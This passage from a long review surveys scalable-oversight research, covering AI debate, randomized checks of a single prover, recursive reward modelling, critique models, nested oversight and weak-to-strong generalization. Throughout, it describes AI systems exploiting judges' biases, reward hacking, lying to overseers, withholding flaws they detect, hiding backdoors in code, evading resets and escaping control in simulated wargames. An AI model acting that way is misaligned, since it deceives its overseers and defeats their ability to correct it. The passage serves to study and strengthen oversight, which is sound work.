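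But the judge doesn't improve along with the debaters. Stronger debaters can search more thoroughly for things the judge gets wrong, as the players in the digit experiment did with 8s and 9s. Elasky and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues (2022), who found that larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticize. They also cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but in every game the rate fell as the stronger system improved.

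Researchers who trained models by debate have also reported mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training produced less reward hacking (earning high scores in unintended ways) than ordinary training on AI feedback. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute reported at the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases.

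Irving and colleagues considered an extreme version of this in 2018, in which an AI system talks the judge into doing something dangerous. They thought a single short statement was unlikely to succeed, and that the opponent could win by exposing the attempt. But they acknowledged that this protection might fail if the first successful manipulation freed the system from human control, because later training could not then correct it.

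Ordinary mistakes are a problem even without manipulation. If nearly everyone holds a false belief, a debater whose case relies on it has an advantage over an equally able opponent. That debater only has to steer the debate towards the belief, while the opponent has to change the judge's mind about it in a few short statements.

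## Conclusions that survive a few wrong human answers

A debater can win with a false claim by steering the debate towards a question the judge gets wrong. If such questions are rare, developers can limit the damage by accepting only conclusions that would stand even if a few of the judge's answers were wrong. They can also use this idea to check an AI system that has no opponent.

### A long computation that asks a person questions

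Theorists model this kind of oversight as a computation that is too long to run in full and in which a person answers questions at some steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) gives the example of reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, drop any with clear flaws in their methods, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. A computer can do much of this, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgment.

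In the model, a machine M follows the instructions and sends the questions of judgment to a human oracle, H. H is a black box, so M can get answers but can't see how H reaches them. M(H) is the conclusion M would reach if it put every question to H. Overseers want to know M(H) without asking H all those questions.

With two debaters, the person has to answer fewer questions. Alice runs M and writes out every step, predicting the person's answers as she goes. Bob can make the same predictions, so he points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the person judges only that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that the number of questions the person must answer need not grow with the length of the computation. After training, developers don't ask a person, and they trust Alice's output unless Bob finds a fault in it.

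### Answers that vary at random

People don't always answer the same question in the same way. In a second version of the protocol, the oracle therefore answers yes to each question with some probability, independently each time. Alice has to state that probability. For example, she may say that 75% of raters would call a study clearly flawed. If Bob disputes this, developers ask many raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the study clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

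The raters can't detect very small errors in Alice's probabilities, and over a long computation these could add up to a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras rule this out by requiring M to be K-Lipschitz at H. This means that for every other oracle H′,

change in the probability that M outputs yes < K × (largest change in the probability of a yes to any one question),

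where both changes are those caused by replacing H with H′.

K is large for a machine that asks 100 questions and outputs yes only if every answer is yes. If each answer is yes with probability 99.9%, the machine outputs yes about 90% of the time. Lowering each probability by one percentage point cuts this to 33%, so K is at least 57. K is only about 2.5 for a machine that asks the same question 101 times and follows the majority, if each answer is right 80% of the time.

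The number of human answers needed grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. It is also far from practical, because even at K = 1 the published version collects about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step.

The Lipschitz condition doesn't help with a question the person always gets wrong. The probability of a right answer is then 0 instead of 1, the largest possible change, so the condition puts no useful limit on the effect. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open whether debate could tolerate wrong answers to a limited set of questions.

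### Letting the opponent overwrite answers

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a form of debate meant to reach conclusions that survive a few wrong human answers. Irving assumes that the person is wrong on at most a share ε of the questions in some error distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob first marks a set of questions making up at most a share ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.

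If Alice's statement is false, Bob can mark the questions that the person gets wrong and supply the right answers. The debate then goes as it would with a person who never made mistakes. But Bob can also use his allowance to replace right answers with wrong ones, so Alice wins only if her argument holds up whichever answers he changes.

For example, if μ consists of 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, Bob can overwrite ten answers. Alice still wins if her argument needs 60 yes answers out of 100 and she has 75. If it needs all 100, she loses even if all 100 were yes before Bob's changes, because he only has to change one.

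This result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, Bob may not know where the person goes wrong. Irving expects that something useful can still be proved about limited debaters, but isn't confident.

The set of marked questions would also be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. To find out whether Bob has marked a question, one asks Cliff, then resets Cliff to the saved state so that the next answer can't depend on this one. Developers can ask Cliff about a random sample of questions from μ to check that the marked share is small enough.

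However, Cliff has to work out in advance which answers Bob will want to overwrite, anywhere in a huge tree of possible arguments. Choosing them as the debate proceeds would be easier, but different branches of the tree can lead to the same question, and Irving doesn't know how to divide the allowance between those branches.

### Ordinary questions and debaters' questions

The guarantee also depends on the choice of μ, which could describe the questions people ordinarily face or the ones that trained debaters end up asking them. Irving warns that these can be very different. If people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, debaters might learn to ask almost only questions from that 1%.

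Neither choice is satisfactory. Developers can watch the debaters to learn which questions they ask, but have little reason to assume that people rarely get those questions wrong. A low error rate is more plausible for ordinary questions, but with that choice Bob's allowance may be so large that Alice can't defend true claims.

Wei Dai illustrated the second problem in a comment on Irving's post. In his example, a device replaces the human oracle and always reports correctly whether a given computer program will eventually stop, and μ gives every program equal weight. When Alice makes a claim about one program, the relevant answers are a tiny share of the total, so Bob can overwrite them all. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the device. Dai wasn't sure how well this analogy applies to human judges, but the same arithmetic applies to any narrow subject. If one ordinary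 question in 10,000 concerns a particular contract, a 1% allowance is a hundred times what Bob needs to overwrite every answer about it.

Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε without knowing the right answers. Irving replied that more careful human judgments could sometimes help. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until debate stopped being useful for the task, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this isn't a great option, since it bases ε on what keeps debate useful rather than on what is safe.

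### Checking one AI system at random

Debate works only if one of two equally capable systems argues for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) drops that assumption. In its protocols, a single AI system, the prover, claims that M(H) is yes, and an overseer tests the claim.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no protocol can do this efficiently for every computation. A machine might ask a million unrelated questions and produce an output that depends on every answer. A dishonest prover needs to lie about only one answer, and the other answers don't reveal which one. Without a Bob to point to the lie, the overseer would have to check nearly all of them. Classic results about single provers avoid this problem by turning the computation into polynomials and testing them at random values. A person can't take part in that test, because a random value doesn't correspond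 to any question a person could answer.

Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore restrict the problem to robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes its output. The prover then has to lie about more than that fraction of the answers to get a false output accepted, so the overseer can look for lies by checking randomly chosen answers.

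In their simplest protocol, the prover runs M and lists every question with its prediction of the person's answer. It sends the overseer a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so the prover can't change the list later. It also gives a separate cryptographic proof that M would reach the claimed output from those answers. The overseer then asks the person a random sample of the questions and rejects the claim if any answer differs from the one on the list.

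If a false conclusion needs more than 1% of the answers to be wrong, each random check has more than a 1% chance of finding a lie. The chance that 300 checks all miss is at most 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the overseer catches a false conclusion at least about 95% of the time. This is true whether the list has thirty thousand entries or thirty million.

Random checks are much worse than an opponent at finding a single lie. If one answer in a million is a lie, 300 random checks will find it only 0.03% of the time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) explains that in a debate, the opponent, Bob, points to the alleged error and the judge checks only that spot.

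Chen, Kalai and Xi also consider computations that aren't robust but whose oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. So if the prover's answers follow the wrong polynomial, one query to the oracle, at a point chosen at random from a million, is enough to reveal it at least 99.9% of the time.

This could work for a database, because there is a standard way to extend its entries to a low-degree polynomial. It is hard to see how it could work for a person, because the overseer would need answers at arbitrary points between the real questions, and there is no question halfway between "Is clause 12 fair?" and "Is clause 13 fair?"

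### Rewinding the prover

The cryptographic fingerprint is unnecessary if the prover runs on the overseer's own computers. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the overseer saves the prover's state once the prover has worked out its answers. The overseer asks about one entry, restores the saved state, and asks about another. The restored prover has no record of the earlier questions, so it can't adjust its answers to them. This guarantee fails if the prover can store information somewhere the overseer doesn't reset.

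The number of questions the person must answer is proportional to 1/ε. When ε is 1%, one run of the protocol takes 180 questions and accepts a false claim at most a third of the time. Further runs reduce that risk. Unlike the fingerprint version's guarantee, this one holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage because AI is subjecting the unproven assumptions behind cryptography to closer scrutiny.

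They tested the protocol with the kind of digit-guessing network that served as the judge in Irving and colleagues' 2018 debate experiment. For each image, M used the network to judge whether each of many random six-pixel views showed a particular digit. M output yes if more than half of these judgments were yes.

The overseer needed a median of about 76 queries to the network, whether M used 256 views or 2^26 (about 67 million). On a typical image, a false output required misreporting roughly 31% of the answers. Each check therefore had nearly a one in three chance of finding a lie, and 76 checks reduced the chance of accepting a false claim to about one in a trillion.

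Guan and colleagues describe the test as a proof of concept. They used 50 images on which the majority was right by a comfortable margin, so the results don't show that robustness is common. An overseer could have estimated these majorities without a prover by sampling about as many views. The protocol is needed only when M does something more complicated with the answers, such as using them to choose later questions, which M didn't do here. For the largest computations, the prover took about 60 times as long as running M directly.

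### What the person would say and what is true

If the network had mistaken a badly written 4 for a 9 in most views, the protocol would have certified the digit as a 9, because the overseer compares the prover's answers with the network's and nobody checks the network's answers against the actual digit. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that proofs of this kind treat human judgments as defining what is correct. They establish what the computation would output with this particular person, which may not be the truth. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* accordingly lists the stability of the argument and the quality of the human input as separate assumptions.

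Robustness can also help with the person's mistakes, but those mistakes use up part of the same margin. Suppose a false conclusion requires more than 3% of the answers to differ from the right ones, and the person is wrong on 1%. A prover who wants that conclusion must then differ from the person on more than 2% of the questions, so the overseer has to look for lies that occur at that lower rate.

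| Share of M's questions the person gets wrong | Share the prover must still lie about | Checks needed to catch a false conclusion 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | More than 3% | 99 |
| 1% | More than 2% | 149 |
| 2% | More than 1% | 299 |
| 2.9% | More than 0.1% | 2,995 |
| More than 3% | Possibly none | No number is enough |

The relevant error rate is the one on the questions M asks in the case at hand. A person who is wrong on 1% of questions about contracts written by lawyers could be wrong on more than 3% when the contracts come from an AI system trained to pass the review.

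Both single-prover protocols also assume that the person always answers a given question the same way. If the person departs from their usual answer 1% of the time, an honest prover has about a 95% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. If the margin is wide, the overseer can allow for this by tolerating a few mismatches. For example, if a false conclusion required lying about more than 10% of the answers, an honest prover would average 3 mismatches in 300 checks and a dishonest one more than 30, so a limit of 12 would nearly always separate them.

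In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's model, a person questions an AI system about a claim and may carry out any check incorrectly. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but a true claim more likely to fail. Their guarantees require an upper limit on the person's error rate, which whoever applies the model has to supply.

### When later questions depend on earlier answers

The calculation in the table is straightforward if M's questions are fixed in advance, but in many tasks one answer determines what M asks next. Guan and colleagues, like Chen, Kalai and Xi, therefore count an answer as a lie only if it is wrong for the question M actually asked. An early lie can change every later question and still count as one lie. The computation is therefore robust only if no small set of early answers can change the conclusion.

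This also makes the person's errors harder to limit. Suppose an early question in the caffeine review is whether memory tests count as a measure of learning. The person would say no, but the prover answers yes, which brings in hundreds of memory studies. The prover then accurately predicts the person's answers about those studies. The overseer's random checks will probably miss the one lie, and the review now relies on the person's judgment of memory research, which may be much worse than their judgment of exam results. To be sure of the truth, developers would need a limit on the person's errors along every path a few lies could open, including paths an honest run would never take.

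### Which tasks are robust

Chen, Kalai and Xi think it natural to assume that computations based on human judgment are robust, because an output that a few human mistakes could change wouldn't mean much. But they leave it to future work to find out which realistic oversight tasks meet this condition.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to tell robust arguments from delicate ones. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she cites don't support it, so her opponent, Bob, has at least a one in four chance of finding a mistake by checking one at random. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single mistake would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. In the paper's protocol,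 Bob wins if he shows that Alice's argument is this sensitive.

They measure sensitivity by a number ρ, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Bob can always choose subclaims so that he has at least a 1/ρ chance of catching a lie. If the debate goes through d levels of subclaims, his chance is at least 1/ρ^d, so he may need about ρ^d attempts. With three levels, 99 subclaims per claim and a ρ of 4, he may need about 64 attempts, while the bottom of the tree has 970,299 subclaims. An ε-robust computation has a ρ of at most about 1/ε. A low ρ is equivalent to the stability that Brown-Cohen and colleagues require in prover-estimator debate.

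Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can use fundamentally fewer than ρ^d queries if it treats human judgment as a black box. To check more delicate arguments efficiently, researchers would have to use some knowledge of how people judge.

Some of the tasks that motivate this research depend on conclusions that aren't robust. Chen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that drafts a long legal contract. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* uses the same example and notes that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. The claim that every clause is sound is false if even one clause is bad. If a contract has 1,000 clauses and one is bad, checking 300 at random has only a 30% chance of finding it.

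Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, by rephrasing each question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. For the contract, this doesn't protect against a lying prover. If five people judge each clause, there are 5,000 answers, and the prover has to lie about three of them to make the bad clause pass. That is 0.06% of the answers, down from 0.1% with one person per clause. Adding more people brings the share closer to 0.05%.

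Asking several people can still reduce the effect of one person's mistakes, provided they don't all make the same ones. Rephrasing the question has a similar limit, since someone with a false belief will probably give the same wrong answer to every version. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in scalable oversight.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that many alignment research tasks have no clear criteria for success and that human judgment on them is systematically flawed. If reviewers make the same mistakes on enough of the questions in such a task, a false conclusion can pass every random check even if the prover never lies.

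## Breaking a task into parts without multiplying mistakes

A robust computation needs a set of instructions, like those for the caffeine review, but nobody has written them for most hard tasks. In recursive oversight, people break up the task as they go, with AI help, and a mistake in one part can spread to the final answer.

### Training a model on a team of its own copies

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method called iterated amplification. It starts with a human expert, H, and an untrained model, X. Suppose H has to decide which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. H can ask one copy of X a smaller question, such as which design costs more, ask other copies about delays or risks, and then combine their answers to reach a decision. X then trains to predict the answers that H and the copies produce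 together.

At first X answers at random, so the team can answer only what H could answer alone. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then give X easy subquestions, which lets the team answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those by itself. The next team is H and copies of the improved X. If all goes well, X will eventually approximate an enormous team of copies of H, although each round splits a question only once.

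To save H's time, another model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers, and this imitator generates most of the training data.

Christiano and colleagues contrast amplification with inferring people's values from their behaviour, which requires a model of human thinking that can't be identified from behaviour alone. Amplification needs no such model because it defines a good answer as the one the human reaches by splitting questions and combining the answers. The drawback is that the trained model also learns any mistake the human makes consistently.

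The experiments tested amplification on five kinds of puzzle, including finding the shortest route through a network. X, the model being trained, learned to solve them almost as quickly through amplification as it did from correct answers. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question. But a fixed algorithm stood in for H, the human who splits the questions, and it always split them correctly, so the tests don't show whether people can split real tasks.

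### A helper for each round of judging

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a related method, recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people judge work instead of answering questions. Developers first train an agent, A₁, on tasks that people can evaluate unaided, using a reward model fitted to those people's feedback. A₁ then helps people evaluate the work of A₂, A₂ helps them evaluate A₃, and so on.

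One proposed example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. People would need far too long to grade enough novels to train it, so assistant agents would summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. People would grade the novels using these reports, a reward model would learn from the grades, and the novel-writing agent would be trained to score well on the reward model. Developers would already have trained the assistants in the same way, on tasks simple enough for people to judge.

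Both methods assume that hard tasks split into parts that people can judge. For amplification, splitting the task only has to help a little. If ten copies of X working with H do 10% better than one copy alone, X can still learn from the team.

Leike and colleagues also assume that judging work is usually easier than producing it. They acknowledge that this can fail for yes-or-no questions. If an agent says only that a bridge is safe, checking the answer may take as much work as finding it. They suggest asking for an explanation too, since explanations are usually easier to check than to write.

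The parts must also cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether a novel copies an existing book, the AI writing it may learn to plagiarize. One agent could propose a list of things to check and another could look for omissions, but the person still has to recognize a real omission.

Finally, errors must not grow from one level to the next. Leike and colleagues call this an important open question. If errors stay within bounds, each agent would be a good enough helper for training the next, and one could argue by induction that the whole series of agents is trustworthy.

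### How mistakes add up

Splitting a question in two, then splitting each part in two, and so on for ten rounds gives 1,024 small questions. If each answer independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the probability that all of them are right is 0.999^1024, or about 36%. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their puzzles. The team was slightly less accurate on questions that needed one more level of splitting, because it needed several correct answers from X, which was slightly less accurate than the team it imitated.

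Repeating the work can keep errors down. If three independent attempts at a question each have a 10% chance of being wrong, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Taking the majority of three such majorities reduces the error rate to 0.23%. But if a shared misconception makes every attempt fail on 2% of questions, repetition can't bring the error rate below 2%.

| Cause of the 10% error | One attempt | Majority of three | Majority of three majorities | Further layers |
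|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes only | 10% | 2.8% | 0.23% | Approaches 0% |
| Misconception on 2% of questions, independent mistakes on the rest | 10% | 3.9% | 2.1% | Never below 2% |

Even a much smaller rate of shared error can make a large task fail. Taking the majority answer from three independent attempts at each of the 1,024 questions raises the chance of getting them all right from 36% to 99.7%. If a tenth of the errors are shared, so that all three attempts get the same one question in 10,000 wrong, the chance rises only to about 90%.

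Leike and colleagues ask whether training could dampen small mistakes instead of amplifying them. Voting can do this if the error rate starts low enough. Suppose every answer requires four correct subanswers, each chosen by majority vote among three independent attempts. If attempts at the bottom level are wrong 5% of the time, the error rate falls to 2.9%, 1.0% and 0.1% over the next three levels. If they are wrong 10% of the time, it rises to 10.7%, 12.2% and 15.5%, and reaches 89% after six levels. The error rate falls only if it starts below a threshold slightly above 9%. These figures assume that nobody makes a mistake when splitting questions or combining answers.

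### Clear-cut steps and vaguer ones

Splitting a task works very well when every step has a definite answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), language models voted on each move of a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle and solved it, in over a million moves, without a single error. Without voting, a system that made one error per million moves would finish correctly only about 35% of the time. A few moves took notably more rounds of voting than the others, but the errors were independent enough for voting to correct them. The puzzle has a known solution method, so nobody had to work out how to divide it.

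Factored cognition is the more ambitious idea that people's reasoning in general can be split into small tasks, each done separately. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of it on questions about which the language model GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model split each question into about nine subquestions, and people answered the ones on which its confidence was below 80%. The model then combined all the answers.

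This improved people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages, 18 on a set of very hard academic questions and 10 on factual questions that required searching. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 41.7 points. These figures are rough, and the science result comes from about 15 questions at most. Human judgment also contributed little to the 25-point gain, because people received only 0.5% of the subquestions about long passages.

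On three tests of spotting deception, splitting made no difference. Given a conversation in which an AI system might be deceiving a user about gardening, the model produced subquestions about gardening but none about whether the AI system was behaving suspiciously. People could have answered every subquestion correctly and still missed the deception. Leike and colleagues warned about this omission, and asking more people the same subquestions wouldn't fix it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes splitting an evaluation without losing its purpose as an open problem.

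### Helpers that point out flaws

A helper can write a critique of the whole piece of work instead of dividing up the evaluation. The person then checks specific complaints, which should be easier than finding the flaws.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test in which people looked for flaws in summaries. Those who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. When a summary's writer had deliberately planted a flaw, people with critiques found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the flaws reported with critiques valid, about the same as the 73% without, so people weren't accepting every critique.

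In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into a chatbot's programs and trained a critic, CriticGPT, on people's ratings of critiques. Because the programmers knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had found them. CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than experienced reviewers who spent about 50 minutes on each program. On bugs the chatbot had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

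However, CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and its longer critiques listed more real bugs and more imaginary ones. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They therefore removed some of the critic's errors, as recursive methods require.

People are worse at correcting a helper that proposes answers. In another of Xu and colleagues' experiments, people saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

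A helper may also fail to mention a flaw it can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could detect that a summary was flawed with how well they could describe the flaw. Larger models wrote better critiques, even of their own work, but there was no clear sign that their critiques were catching up with their ability to detect flaws. The models may therefore have detected problems that they didn't explain. A developer could show people the model's estimated probability that a summary is flawed, but they would have no stated flaw to check.

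### Critiques of critiques

If checking a critique is easier than writing one, people might be able to oversee very difficult work by judging critiques of critiques. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 graduates and several sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered the questions. Others wrote critiques, in which they compared two of those answers and gave their own. Others compared two of these critiques, and so on.

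On school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for the original answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques and 94% at the next level. Much of this improvement came from the extra work. The full chain of critiques takes about as much effort as seven separate answers, and a majority vote among seven answers was right 86% of the time. The last gain, from 91% to 94%, is a difference of two questions.

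The results were less consistent when people judged AI systems' answers and critiques on harder questions. With the larger of two models, people's accuracy in mathematics rose from 44% unaided to 69% when they compared its answers and 70% when they compared its critiques. It fell to 66% at the next level, and that level lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of subject and model. The researchers also left out questions that a model always got wrong, which excluded its most consistent mistakes.

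AI systems gained little from critiquing their own answers and then their own critiques, apparently because they often failed to correct errors in the answers and critiques they compared. On difficult questions, one model found the right answer only 1.1% of the time when comparing two wrong answers and 1.6% of the time when comparing two wrong critiques, so an error shared by both inputs nearly always carried over to the next level. When only one of the two was wrong, the model was correct only slightly more than half the time.

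More levels of checking may help on problems where the judges can still learn something new. But these results don't show that every level makes judging easier, and rebuttals made no measurable difference in Elasky and colleagues' debates.

### Overseeing a stronger system in stages

Recursive oversight could also fail if a helper is less capable than the system it checks, or if that system tries to evade it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a chain of AI overseers would succeed against such a system. In what they call nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one.

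They measured ability with Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games out of eleven. Each model had a general rating, taken from Chatbot Arena, and separate ratings for how well it oversaw others and how well it evaded oversight in a particular game. The chance that a chain of n steps succeeds is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the overseer's chance of winning at that step. Using more steps makes the gap at each one smaller but creates more chances to fail.

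Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, but overseeing is easier than evading, so an overseer has a 600-point advantage over a system of equal general ability. If skill at both roles rises point for point with general ability, oversight succeeds 24% of the time with one step, 58% with two, 68% with four (the best number), 61% with ten and 46% with twenty. If evading is easier than overseeing, adding steps doesn't help.

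Engels and colleagues had models play four games, then used the results to calculate the success rate of the best chain when the final system was 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group identify its one hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a flaw that another model hid in a program | 10.0% |
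| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The result for debate is less impressive than it looks because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

Engels and colleagues tested single steps and multiplied the results instead of running a whole chain. This treats the steps as independent, but a mistake at one step could make later mistakes more or less likely. The models also acted deceptively because the researchers had told them to, and the hidden flaws in the programs were often obvious to people. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of the risk from future systems. The calculation does show that an overseer that usually wins may not be good enough, since a ten-step chain with a 90% chance of success at each step succeeds only 35% of the time.

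### Parts that experts still disagree about

Many important tasks can't be broken down entirely into simple questions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging whether a new AI system is scheming. Part of this task is deciding how relevant an experiment on a different model is to the new one. Experts may disagree about that, and misjudging it could invalidate the overall assessment. Most existing proposals assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly.

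Bowkis and colleagues reply that splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. This is a reasonable standard, but the parts may have to be much easier. Suppose reviewers are right 70% of the time when they judge a safety assessment as a whole. They then split it into ten parts and must judge every part correctly. If they have a 5% chance of error on each part, and the errors are independent, they get all ten right only about 60% of the time. They would need about 96.5% accuracy on each part to match their original 70%. They could be less accurate if the overall assessment could still be right despite a few mistakes.

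Shared mistakes affect split tasks differently from votes. If the same misconception causes errors in several parts, those errors are concentrated in fewer assessments, so reviewers get all ten parts right more than 60% of the time. But adding reviewers who hold the same misconception won't correct the assessments it affects. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how much of alignment research can be split into parts that are easier to judge.

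## Teachers whose mistakes a stronger student does not copy

Splitting a task helps only if people can judge the parts. If they keep misjudging them, developers could still train a strong model on the flawed labels, an approach called weak-to-strong generalization. The strong model, called the student, can become more accurate than its teacher only if it fails to learn some of the teacher's mistakes.

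### A small model teaching a large one

Testing this on tasks beyond human ability is difficult, because nobody has the right answers to compare with the student's. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the human teacher with a small language model. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on one task) using correct labels, then had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They fine-tuned a large model on the small model's labels and compared its answers with the true ones. They also fine-tuned a second copy of the large model on true labels, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

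Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy)/(ceiling − teacher's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on true labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 80% and the copy 90%, the PGR is 20/30, so the student has recovered two thirds of the gap. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that the wrong labels did no harm.

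The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Often above 50% for the largest students, but about 25% with the smallest teacher | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the 25% to nearly 80% |
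| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 40% with teachers closer to the student | Passing the labels through a series of intermediate models |
| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Training the student on the replies first, without the preferences, which added 10–20 points |

The students nearly always did better than their teachers. This surprised many people in 2023, because ordinary fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce the teacher's labels, including the mistakes. But the gains were smallest on the last task, the one RLHF depends on.

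### Two teachers who are wrong equally often

Suppose two teachers label answers to arithmetic questions as right or wrong, and each mislabels 20% of them. The questions fall into five equally common types, and the student can tell the types apart and work out the answers. One teacher makes mistakes at random. The other mislabels every answer to a percentage question but labels the other four types perfectly.

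The first teacher's student can't predict which labels will be wrong, because nothing in the questions shows which ones. It could memorize the mistakes, but that wouldn't help it predict the teacher's label for a new question. The best rule it can learn is to label answers correctly, which matches the teacher 80% of the time. With enough examples, it can get almost everything right, for a PGR close to 1.

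The second teacher's student can do better at matching its teacher's labels, because the rule "label correctly, except for percentages, where right and wrong are swapped" fits all of them. The correct rule contradicts a fifth of the labels, so training pushes the student away from it. The student ends up with the teacher's 20% error rate and a PGR of 0.

Whether a mistake is predictable depends on the student as well as the teacher. A student that could do percentages but could not easily represent "this question is about percentages" would struggle to learn the exception, and might treat the second teacher's mistakes as noise. A stronger student can therefore be at a disadvantage, because it can recognize more of the patterns in its teacher's errors.

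Burns and colleagues compared fully reproducible errors with random ones in a simplified setting. A student with access to every feature the teacher used could reproduce the teacher's judgments exactly, and it hardly improved on them. When they instead flipped true labels at random to produce the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the labels of a teacher the student could reproduce, the student did not copy the flips but kept the teacher's own mistakes, so it was roughly as accurate as that teacher.

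Another test made copying trivial by writing the teacher's label into every question. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers had produced a PGR of about 0.8 on the original tasks, but it produced only 0.05 in this test.

Small language models' mistakes fall between these extremes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had finished one pass through the training data. The student seems to have learned the intended task first and the teacher's mistakes later. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to PGR on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the true answers.

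More labels normally help a learner, but here they can hurt because they give the student more opportunity to learn its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that with infinite data, a student that simply fits its teacher's labels should imitate the teacher perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.

The student must also have some grasp of the right concept already, since the teacher's labels don't fully convey it. An experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests that training on flawed labels can make the right answers easier to read from a model's internal activations, even where the model doesn't give them. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations, on true labels, and it was right 72% of the time on average. After they fine-tuned the model on a weak teacher's labels, a new probe was right 78% of the time, noticeably more often than the fine-tuned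 model itself.

### Mistakes with correctly labelled neighbours

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out when a student can't copy its teacher's mistakes without making other mistakes. In their running example, the teacher is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

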